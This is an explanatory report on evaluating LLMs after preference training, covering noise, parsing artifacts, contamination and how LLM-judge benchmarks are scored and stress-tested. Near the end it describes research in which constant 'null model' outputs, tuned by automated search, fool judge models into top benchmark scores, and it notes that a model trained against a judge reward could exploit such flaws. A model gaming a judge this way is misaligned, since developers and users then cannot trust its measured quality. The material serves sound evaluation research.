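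Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was run on six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. Repeating the run, or changing the software or hardware, changed the result on 1.3 to 2.8% of items, even though the model always chose its most probable token. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of the additions can slightly alter the probabilities. None of the tests flagged these harmless changes.

A version that used 8-bit numbers in its attention calculations changed the result on 9.0% of items and lost 0.79 points, with a pooled p-value of about 0.00002. Another 8-bit version changed the result on 8.7% of items and lost no points. Evaluators therefore need to compare how many items became wrong with how many became right, rather than just count the changes.

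Kübler and colleagues claim more than their evidence supports when they say they can confidently attribute a fall of only 0.3 points to real damage. On Llama-3.3-70B, the three p-values for a 0.29-point fall were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. The researchers flag a model if any of the three is below 0.05, which guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most 15%. A 0.61-point fall in another version of the same model, with a pooled p-value of about 0.00001, is much better evidence that the method can detect small losses.

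The test works for any two models that answer the same items, but preference training may change more answers than quantization does. If it changed a fifth of the 25,282 results, the standard error would be 0.28 points, and a fall of 0.3 points would be indistinguishable from noise.

To reduce the computation needed for testing, Kübler and colleagues also ran the original model ten times with some randomness and removed the MMLU-Pro questions whose result never changed. This cut the test from 12,032 questions to 6,807 and kept 89% of the changed results for the 8-bit attention version. The shortcut is riskier for an aligned model because the removed questions include those the original model always answered correctly, and a loss on one of these would be serious.

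### Variation between test runs and between training runs

Models that sample their answers can score differently on each run of the same test. Lambert gives figures from the development of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers tested 14 models three times each and averaged the standard deviations. The last column below uses these figures to estimate how far two runs of the same model may differ.

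| Benchmark | Standard deviation (points) | Difference between two runs, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 | ±4.1 |
| AlpacaEval 3 | 1.24 | ±3.4 |
| IFEval | 0.88 | ±2.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.56 | ±1.6 |
| AIME 2024, average of 32 runs | 0.54 | ±1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, average of 10 runs | 0.29 | ±0.8 |
| MATH | 0.25 | ±0.7 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | ±0.6 |

Lambert adds that the noise comes partly from the computing set-up, such as how many requests the software processes at once and how it splits the model across processors. LiveCodeBench scores were noisy until the developers averaged ten runs. Repeating that benchmark took little compute because it has few prompts, but doing the same for every benchmark would take a great deal.

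Repeating an evaluation reduces only part of the uncertainty in its result. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the total variance into prediction variance, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and data variance, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs reduces prediction variance, and comparing both models on the same questions reduces the noise from differences in difficulty. According to the paper, doing both can cut the noise by a factor of three to six.

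A paired standard error from one run of each model already covers both kinds of variance, because random changes in the answers show up among the gains and losses, but it doesn't cover variance between training runs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states this limit for its own repeated tests of three published models. The repetitions don't show how a second training run would have turned out, and three results are too few for an interval.

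The number of training runs needed depends on the claim. One run is enough for a developer who is about to release a particular checkpoint, but a researcher who claims that a training method preserves arithmetic has to train several models. Li's two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters differed by 4 points on GSM8K with only the seed changed. Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints also removes some noise, though it does not replace training with new seeds. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that this averaging made a run stopped early a better guide to the final model.

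### An equivalence test of DPO with eight training runs

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used equivalence testing as the main check on capability after DPO and fixed the margin and pass rules in advance. Yuan ran DPO on Qwen3.5-4B from one SFT checkpoint with eight different seeds. The 549 training pairs concerned company filings. Most taught the model to prefer long, detailed answers to shorter ones that left out the figures and dates, and the rest taught it to avoid calling the wrong software tool. The loss averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of each answer and included an SFT term to keep the chosen answers likely.

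Each of the three test tasks had 160 items. In extraction, the model read a passage and returned a company's stock symbol, a section number and a date. In the tool-call task, it wrote a structured request to a program. In routing, it had to reply with one of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

| Task | Before (%) | After, mean of 8 runs (%) | Change (points) | 90% interval over seeds | 90% interval over items | Equivalent within ±5? |
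|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Yes |
| Tool call | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | No |

To pass, a task needed both intervals inside ±5 points and at least seven of the eight runs within that range. The extraction task passed, but the tool-call task failed, only because its interval over items reached −5.31 points.

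That failure depends on handling repeated items correctly. The eight runs lost 45 tool-call answers in total, but these came from only 17 items, and five of those items accounted for 28 of the losses. When eight models fail the same question, their failures aren't eight independent pieces of evidence about other questions. If Yuan had treated the 1,280 answers as independent, the lower bound would have been about −4.4 and the task would have passed.

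Every routing run lost far more than 5 points, but the losses ranged from 16.9 to 45.0 points. A single training run would have been enough to detect serious damage, but not to estimate its size well.

Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because a bare label is least like the long answers that the training rewarded. Three tasks are too few to establish this, and extraction may have held up because many of its items shared a company and section with the training material. The margin of 5 points, or 8 items in 160, was Yuan's judgment and would be generous for many products. Two of the eight seeds had been used in pilot runs before Yuan fixed the plan, but the three verdicts were the same on the other six. No outside party recorded the plan's date. The results come from one small model in which training adjusted 0.034% of the parameters, so other kinds of DPO training may do more or less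 damage.

### When the scoring program misreads the answers

Strict answer matching caused an apparent collapse in extraction scores partway through training. The eight runs averaged 61.6% under strict matching, but 98.8% when Yuan accepted harmless differences in wording, slightly above the score before training. The models had mostly written "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Yuan had noticed this in a pilot run and set the more lenient rule before the main experiment.

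Whether such a change is harmless depends on how the output is used. A person would understand "1", but a program that looks up "Item 1" might fail. A more lenient scorer would not, however, have recovered most of the routing loss. At the end of training, 25.8% of replies gave a valid but wrong label, while 10.6% did not begin with a valid label, often because the model had invented one.

In Li's experiments, the scoring rule determined whether training appeared to help or harm. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 10.69% on GSM8K when the scorer required an exact format, and 62.93% when it searched the reply more flexibly for the answer. Li also gives both scores for single training runs with three methods:

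| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K | Strict (%) | Flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.69 | 62.93 |
| After SFT | 18.04 | 44.28 |
| After DPO | 16.45 | 42.91 |
| After SimPO | 6.90 | 40.56 |

DPO raised the strict score by 5.8 points and lowered the flexible score by 20.0. Li interprets the narrower gap as a sign that training partly corrected the format. But most of the narrowing came from the fall in the flexible score. That fall may reflect a real loss of arithmetic ability, or a new style of answer that the flexible rule also scored incorrectly. Li gives no flexible scores for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models before training, so part of their gains on GSM8K may also come from format.

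A flexible rule for extracting answers isn't always more accurate than a strict one. After SimPO training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.82% under the strict rule and 80.97% under the flexible one, perhaps because the flexible search sometimes picked up the wrong number. DPO scored 83.85% and 84.99%, respectively, so SimPO beat DPO only under the strict rule.

Comparing the probabilities of the answer options avoids parsing, but format can still affect the result. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) scored reading comprehension questions by the probability of each option's number. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on such questions in Arabic, and its average accuracy in six other languages rose from 45.3% to 78.8%. French improved by 33 points, about as much as the average, and letting the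 original model reason before answering produced similar gains. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning mainly taught the task format. In a before-and-after comparison, such a gain could hide a real loss of knowledge.

Training data can also change how a model formats its answers. Lambert notes that one public mathematics collection puts final answers in a box and another introduces them with "The answer is:". A model that learns one convention may lose marks from a scorer built for the other. Lambert adds that a formatting mismatch can cut a score from 60% to nearly zero.

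Bugs in the software that runs a model can have equally large effects. When Kübler and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy appeared to fall from 57% to 18%. The p-value was practically zero, so the drop was not due to chance. They concluded that the cause was probably a bug in the serving software, because the drop was much smaller in a few checks with other software.

Developers should therefore run both checkpoints with the same software version, prompt and hardware, and score the replies with both a strict and a flexible rule. If the two rules disagree, someone should read the items whose result changed, of which there are only 120 in the GSM8K example.

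### How faults in a benchmark affect the comparison

Many faults affect both checkpoints equally, so they cancel when the scores are subtracted. A fault distorts the comparison only if training changed how much it affects the score.

**Wrong answer keys** usually have little effect on the measured size of a regression. Lambert describes incorrect labels as common even in tests that experts wrote. In Humanity's Last Exam, the key to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth is oganesson, a synthetic element that is probably a solid. If 5% of the keys in MMLU are wrong and a true fall of 1.5 points is spread evenly over the questions, the measured fall is 1.4 points. A model that stops giving the correct answer to a mislabelled question loses no credit, and about one time in three it gains credit by choosing the option in the key. Wrong keys can also produce a false regression if the model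 had memorized them and now answers correctly.

**Contamination**, the presence of test items in training data, is harder to judge. If GSM8K problems were in the pretraining text, both checkpoints benefit, and much of the advantage cancels out when their scores are compared. But a model may still reproduce memorized answers after it has become worse at solving new problems, which hides a regression. Training may also disrupt memorized answers without harming the skill, which lowers the score and looks like a regression.

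Developers can check for contamination by searching the training data for word sequences from the test, or by rewriting the problems with new numbers. In the earlier pencil problem, replacing 6 boxes of 24 with 7 boxes of 22 changes the answer from 9 to 19, and a model that still answers 9 has probably memorized the original. If the score falls more on the rewritten problems than on the originals, memorization probably masked part of the loss. Lambert mentions another sign of contamination. Qwen models' benchmark scores rose when researchers trained them with random rewards, which carried no information about which answers were right.

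Weak unit tests tend to hide regressions in code. In the earlier `count_long` task, the correct program counts words with more than `n` letters. A faulty program that counts words with `n` or more letters also returns 2 for "a quiet garden" with `n` set to 4. If the reference model wrote the correct program and the aligned model wrote the faulty one, both would pass. Such scoring errors cancel out in the comparison only if training doesn't change how often these mistakes occur. More test cases, especially at boundaries such as a word of exactly `n` letters, would expose the difference.

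**Test items in the post-training data** can distort the comparison more, because only the later checkpoint has seen them. The resulting gain can hide a loss elsewhere. Tülu 3's developers found HumanEval items in a public coding collection, MATH items in a mathematics collection, and TruthfulQA items in UltraFeedback. Lan and colleagues took their training requests from UltraFeedback and reported that Llama's TruthfulQA score fell by 2.2 points. If their copy still contained the test items, the true fall may have been larger.

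**Ceilings** limit gains more than losses. Before training, Yuan's model failed only 2 of the 160 tool-call items, so its score could fall a lot but hardly rise. Such a test can miss damage to harder skills. A high starting score can also create a false regression. If a developer picks the reference checkpoint because it scored best of several, part of that score was probably luck, and the next model will tend to score lower even if it is just as good. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new items gives a fairer starting point.

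## How AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard produce a score

A preference score depends on the judge model, the judge's instructions, the opponent model if there is one, and the rule that combines the judge's verdicts into one number. Changing only the judge can shift a score as much as a round of preference training does.

### MT-Bench: the average of 160 grades

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote its 80 two-turn questions by hand. In one mathematics question, the user gives f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 0. The user then asks for an x at which f(x) = 0, so a model that got the first part right already has a solution. In a writing question, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

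MT-Bench originally used GPT-4 as its judge. The published score is the mean of 160 grades from 1 to 10, so an 8-point improvement on a single reply raises it by only 0.05.

GPT-4 judged mathematics answers more accurately when it had a reference solution. On ten questions, with the answers shown in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference, and in 3 of 20 when it had first solved the problem separately and was shown its own solution.

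Grading answers one at a time takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair of models. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single grades may miss subtle differences between two models, and may shift more than direct comparisons do when the judge changes.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" also recommends using preference and capability benchmarks together, and its training runs show why. Fine-tuning the base model LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected ChatGPT conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, but its MMLU score only from 35.2 to 37.3. Fine-tuning on the full collection, which had 77 times as much text, brought MMLU to 47.1 and MT-Bench to just 6.00. A developer using only MT-Bench would have seen almost no difference between the two fine-tuned models.

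### AlpacaEval: a win rate with a correction for length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval's procedure. The tested model and GPT-4 Turbo each answer 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge. For each instruction, the software shows the judge both answers in random order and records the probability with which it prefers the tested model's answer. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions would give 60%. A model compared with itself gets 50%.

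The raw win rate depends heavily on length. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic model to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{sd}}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

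Here m is the tested model, b is the opponent, and z_m and z_b are their answers to instruction x. The formula has three parts:

- θ_m − θ_b is the general difference in quality between the two models.
- The middle term is the effect of length. It divides the difference in length by its standard deviation (sd), and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so that beyond a certain point extra text makes almost no difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
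- γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the opponent, and ψ_m − ψ_b adjusts for how much that difficulty matters to each model.

The researchers estimated the difficulties once, using all the models on the leaderboard. They then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.

The length-controlled win rate is the model's prediction for answers of equal length. The difference in length is then zero, tanh(0) is zero, and the middle term disappears:

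$$\text{win rate}_{LC} = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{sigmoid}(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x)\big].$$

Suppose a model's quality term is −0.4, its φ is 1, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. If we ignore the instruction term, the raw win rate is sigmoid(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Without the length term, it is sigmoid(−0.4), or 40%.

The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates across the three prompts from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. On the leaderboard, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places, while several open models with preference training fell. In Yang and colleagues' study, discussed above, online DPO raised the Llama model's raw win rate by 33.7 points but its length-controlled win rate by only 22.7 (from 17.28% to 39.98%). About a third of the apparent gain was therefore associated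 with longer answers.

The correction can also remove too much. If a model writes more on the instructions where extra detail helps the user, the correction counts part of that benefit as an effect of length and removes it. Developers should report both win rates, since neither is the true preference score.

### Arena-Hard: 1,000 verdicts on 500 prompts

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard to separate strong models better, as they explain in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They started with 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena and selected 500 of them in four steps:

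1. They removed duplicates, conversations of several turns and prompts in languages other than English, and grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics.
2. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy.
3. They discarded prompts with fewer than 6 points and topics with an average below 5.
4. They drew two prompts from each of 250 of the remaining topics.

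A cluster of greetings averaged 2.7 points and a cluster of questions about American presidents averaged 3.2, so Arena-Hard includes neither. The selection favours technical problems, so a developer whose preference training mainly improves everyday advice may see little change in their Arena-Hard score.

For each prompt, the judge first writes its own answer. It then compares the two models' answers with its own, looks for mistakes, and considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise. It gives one of five verdicts: the first answer is significantly better than the second, slightly better, about equal, slightly worse or significantly worse. A significant loss lowers a model's score more than a slight one. The software repeats each comparison with the answers in the opposite order, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model.

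Li and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts and convert the result into a win rate against the opponent, a March 2023 version of GPT-4 in their paper. Since every comparison involves the same opponent, this step alone gives roughly the weighted share of wins. It is more useful with style control, which adds differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the model and then excludes them from the score, as AlpacaEval does with length.

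Finally, the software estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws verdicts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, recomputes the scores, and does this 100 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval, which for most models extends about 2 points either side of the score.

### How ties change a win rate

An invented example with five prompts shows how much the counting rule can matter. Each entry is the result for the aligned model.

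| Prompt | Its answer shown first | Its answer shown second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | Win |
| 2 | Win | Loss |
| 3 | Tie | Win |
| 4 | Loss | Loss |
| 5 | Win | Tie |

The ten verdicts include 5 wins, 2 ties and 3 losses. Counting ties as half a win gives a win rate of (5 + 1)/10 = 60%, and dropping them gives 5/8, or 62.5%. When Zheng and colleagues compared judges with people, they used a more cautious rule, under which a model wins a prompt only if the judge picks its answer in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts count as ties. The table then contains 1 win, 3 ties and 1 loss, for a win rate of 50%, so whether the same verdicts show an improvement can depend on the scoring rule.

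### How well the judges agree with people

To test GPT-4 as a judge, Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the MT-Bench questions. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who each compared answers to at least 20 questions and together cast about 3,000 votes. They defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges, such as GPT-4 and one person, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen comparison.

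| First-turn answers | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| With ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The better-known figure for agreement between GPT-4 and people, 85%, omits about 36% of the comparisons, those in which either the person or GPT-4 gave a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. These are often the close cases. Agreement rose with the difference between the models, from about 70% for the most evenly matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal.

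*RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference training, mentions that AlpacaEval was validated against 20,000 human annotations. Dubois and colleagues instead compared AlpacaEval's ranking of whole models with Chatbot Arena's, which they used as the human standard. Length control raised the rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The p-value for this increase was 0.07, so the evidence that length control improved the ranking was suggestive but not conclusive.

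Li and colleagues considered rank correlation too coarse and added two measures. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Confidence agreement gives a pair +1 if the benchmark and Chatbot Arena both separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them. They applied both measures to 20 leading models as of April 2024.

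| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Confidence agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Rank correlation | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |

MT-Bench has a rank correlation close to the others', but it separated fewer than a quarter of the pairs. The paper defines agreement as an average over all pairs, but the reported figures can't have been calculated that way, because unseparated pairs would count as zero and agreement could then never exceed separability. Li and colleagues probably averaged over only the pairs that Chatbot Arena separated. The gap between MT-Bench and the other two benchmarks is large either way.

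The abstract reports a higher correlation between Arena-Hard and human rankings, 98.6%. This figure includes only human votes on hard English prompts and applies style control to both Arena-Hard and those votes.

### Why a correct ranking can miss a small gain

The 20 models in that comparison ranged from Vicuna-33B, which scored 8.6% on Arena-Hard, to systems that scored above 60%. A developer comparing two checkpoints of one model needs to detect a much smaller difference.

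Rank correlation barely reflects such differences. Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 models correctly except that it swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. It gets all ten pairs wrong, but its rank correlation with the true order is still 0.985. Li and colleagues give checkpoints from the same training run as a case where separability matters.

Errors by the judge also shrink small gains. Suppose people prefer the aligned model's answer to the reference model's 60% of the time, and the judge agrees with them on 70% of comparisons, the figure for closely matched models. If its errors are equally likely in either direction, the measured win rate is

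$$0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.3=54\%.$$

The 10-point advantage has shrunk to 4 points. With one verdict on each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so a significance test would miss the gain more than a third of the time. Two checkpoints may well give more similar answers than the models in Zheng and colleagues' study, and the judge could then agree with people even less often.

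The three benchmarks give conflicting results for small gains. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with 13 preference methods. All 13 raised its AlpacaEval win rate, both raw and length-controlled, but 10 left its MT-Bench score below the SFT model's 7.71. Most of the MT-Bench differences were under 0.25, so the conflict could be noise. It could also come from a difference between the two sets of questions or from something the judge rewards only in direct comparisons, and the published scores don't show which explanation is right.

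### New versions, judges and opponents

Much of what produces the scores has changed, even though the benchmark names have not. AlpacaEval's second version made GPT-4 Turbo the baseline model, and newer versions of both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have followed. Researchers also substitute their own judges. Yang and colleagues, for example, used "GPT-4o-latest", a label that doesn't identify a fixed version, so someone who repeats the test later may unknowingly use a different judge.

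Dubois and colleagues compared three judges on the AlpacaEval instructions, always with GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent. Mistral Large had a win rate of 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus, and 45.5% when it judged its own answers. The 12.8-point difference between GPT-4 Turbo's judgment and Mistral Large's own is about the same as Qwen2.5-7B's gain from online DPO in Yang and colleagues' experiment (34.08% to 46.64%, also length-controlled). All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, so one judge's ranking is more reliable than the size of its scores.

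Changing the judge can make even the ranking worse. On Arena-Hard, confidence agreement with Chatbot Arena was 90.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 66.7% with Claude 3 Opus. Combining the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 91.5%.

Comparing scores from different papers can therefore be misleading. Yang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B SFT model scored 48.5% on Arena-Hard, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 46.6% on Li and colleagues' leaderboard. These scores don't show that a 7-billion-parameter model after SFT alone is better than Meta's finished 70-billion-parameter model, because the two papers used different judges and, according to Yang and colleagues' main text, different opponents.

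A benchmark's agreement with human rankings needs rechecking as models improve. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) compared the benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models from April 2025. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.746 with that ranking, compared with 0.98 a year earlier. Arena-Hard's was 0.905, or 0.882 with style control. The two AlpacaEval figures come from different sets of models and different versions of the human ranking, so the gap between them is not purely a decline in agreement. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are harder to rank. They also caution that Chatbot Arena is not a true gold standard, and that they used it for lack of a better one.

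### Testing models as judges

Liu and colleagues also proposed measuring a model's alignment by how well it judges other models' answers, rather than by judging its own answers. They reasoned that a model that recognizes good answers will probably write them too. To test this, they had GPT-4o rank 15 models by answer quality, then ranked the same models by how often their verdicts on other models' answers matched GPT-4o's. On Arena-Hard prompts, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.971.

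To get that result, Liu and colleagues dropped every comparison on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the answers, about half of those on Arena-Hard. Without this filtering, the correlation was 0.793. It was also lower on AlpacaEval's more open-ended instructions, at 0.839 after filtering.

Their benchmark, AlignEval, has 2,671 items. Each consists of a request, two answers and a stored verdict on which answer is better, from GPT-4o or, in a second version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tested model picks the answer it rates higher, and its score is its agreement with the stored verdicts, adjusted for chance. Because the verdicts are stored, the evaluator doesn't pay to run a judge model. The next table gives each benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking. For the last column, Liu and colleagues averaged each benchmark's ranking with IFEval's.

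| Benchmark | Alone | Averaged with IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.919 | |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, Claude's verdicts | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o's verdicts | 0.856 | 0.946 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 |

AlignEval predicted the human ranking much better than AlpacaEval and nearly as well as Arena-Hard, at lower cost. But IFEval, a capability test that uses no judge, predicted it better on its own than any of the three. This suggests that rankings of very different models largely reflect general ability, which tends to raise all these scores.

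Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the stored verdicts favour models related to the one that produced them. The GPT-4o version ranks an earlier GPT-4o second, and the Claude version ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. They also acknowledge that a developer could raise a model's score by training it as a judge, without improving its answers.

There is also little evidence that the method works for comparing one model before and after preference training, since Liu and colleagues compared separate models. Preference training could change how a model writes while barely changing its ability to compare answers, or the reverse. Rafailov and colleagues found that a similar measure of ranking accuracy hardly predicted win rates after DPO, which is a reason for caution.

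### The reference model as the opponent

An aligned model's preference score means little without the reference model's score under the same conditions. A 40% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo is a large improvement if the reference model had 10% and a decline if it had 45%. With MT-Bench, the developer has to run both models and subtract one score from the other. With AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard, the developer can do the same, or replace the fixed opponent's answers with the reference model's, so that a 50% win rate means no change.

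Direct comparison is usually more sensitive. Suppose the judge prefers the aligned model's answer to the reference model's 60% of the time, or odds of 3 to 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the aligned model's odds against any other opponent are then 1.5 times the reference model's. The table shows this gain on 500 prompts with one verdict each. The standard errors assume that the verdicts on the two checkpoints are independent.

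| Opponent | Reference model's win rate | Aligned model's win rate | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference model itself | 50% (by definition) | 60% | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| A fixed model of equal strength | 50% | 60% | 10.0 | 3.1 |
| A much stronger fixed model | 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| An old, weak fixed model | 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Against the old opponent, the gain is barely larger than its standard error, so the developer could easily dismiss a real improvement as noise. The reference model is a close match by construction, and comparing with it directly avoids adding the error of a second win rate. Real verdicts on the same prompts are partly correlated. This correlation narrows the difference between the first two rows but doesn't restore the points lost when an opponent is badly matched.

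Once Dubois and colleagues' fitted model has coefficients for two language models on the leaderboard, it can predict the win rate between them without any new verdicts. The prediction may fail if the judge's preferences don't follow the formula, for example if the judge prefers model A to B, B to C and C to A.

A fixed opponent is still useful for tracking successive releases, because a series of 55% win rates, each against a different reference model, has no common scale. When the opponent becomes too weak, the developer can replace it and run the last few releases against both the old and new opponents to connect the two sets of scores.

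## Stress tests of preference benchmarks

A judge model can agree with people on most comparisons while relying on features, such as layout, that tend to accompany good answers. Researchers test for this by changing one thing about a comparison and checking whether the verdict changes. It should change if an answer becomes wrong, but not if only the order of the answers changes. Older judges often failed both kinds of test, while newer ones do better on some of these tests.

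### Wrong facts and a rude tone

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge rated five qualities as well as giving an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the correlation across models with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

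These correlations don't prove that style determined the verdicts. The same judge gave all the ratings, so its "style" rating may reflect its general impression, and models with better style were usually also more correct. A second experiment separated the qualities by changing one at a time. The researchers took the answers of the highest-scoring model, a version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, altered all of them in the same way and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

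| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model's score of 40 would fall to about 35 if its answers contained wrong facts, to 15 if they were short and to below 2 if they were sarcastic.

The changes aren't equally large, since a sarcastic rewrite affects every sentence and the factual change affects one claim. Nobody asked people to compare the same altered answers, and people might have marked down the sarcasm just as harshly. The 13% is worrying even without that comparison, because one wrong fact can make a technical answer useless. The experiment doesn't show whether the judge failed to detect the errors or detected them and gave them little weight.

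Feuer and colleagues also compared eight leading models' results on four leaderboards. LiveBench and HELM are collections of tests with known answers, while Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena measure preference. The last column gives the approximate 95% interval for a correlation based on only eight models.

| Pair of leaderboards | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
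| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

The pattern suggests that the two kinds of test measure different things, but with only eight models, the intervals overlap too much to establish this. Leading models also differ little in ability, which tends to lower correlations. In Liu and colleagues' later comparison of 23 models, the instruction-following test IFEval correlated at 0.919 with Chatbot Arena. The claim in *Style Outweighs Substance* that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures is therefore too strong.

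### A constant answer with a winning score

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", which return the same uninformative text whatever the user asks. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the best null model matched or beat the leading scores of October 2024.

| Benchmark | Null model | Leading verified score |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
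| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers designed the text to make the judge misread the comparison, then refined it by automatic search, all without seeing the benchmarks' own requests. Neither rewording the judge's instructions nor adding a filter for unusual text stopped the attack. Constant answers that only praised themselves had length-controlled win rates below 1%, so the judge was not simply favoring any answer that claimed to be good.

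An honest developer is very unlikely to produce such a text by accident, and would notice it on reading a few answers. Capability tests would also expose it, since a constant reply solves no HumanEval tasks and almost no GSM8K problems. The result is therefore little evidence about whether an ordinary rise from 20% to 30% is real. It matters more for public leaderboards, where a high score brings publicity, and for developers who use a judge model to provide the reward during training, which could then exploit a weakness in the judge without anyone intending it. The same kind of text also raises the score of a model that gives real answers, so checking that the answers are relevant isn't enough.

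### Length and formatting

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a judge that prefers them isn't necessarily biased. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated length from information by comparing 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. A second set of pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation that produces headings, lists and bold type. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

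| Judge | Bias toward padded answers | Bias toward markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Length bias thus depends on the judge. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even those that favored padded answers could recognize missing content.

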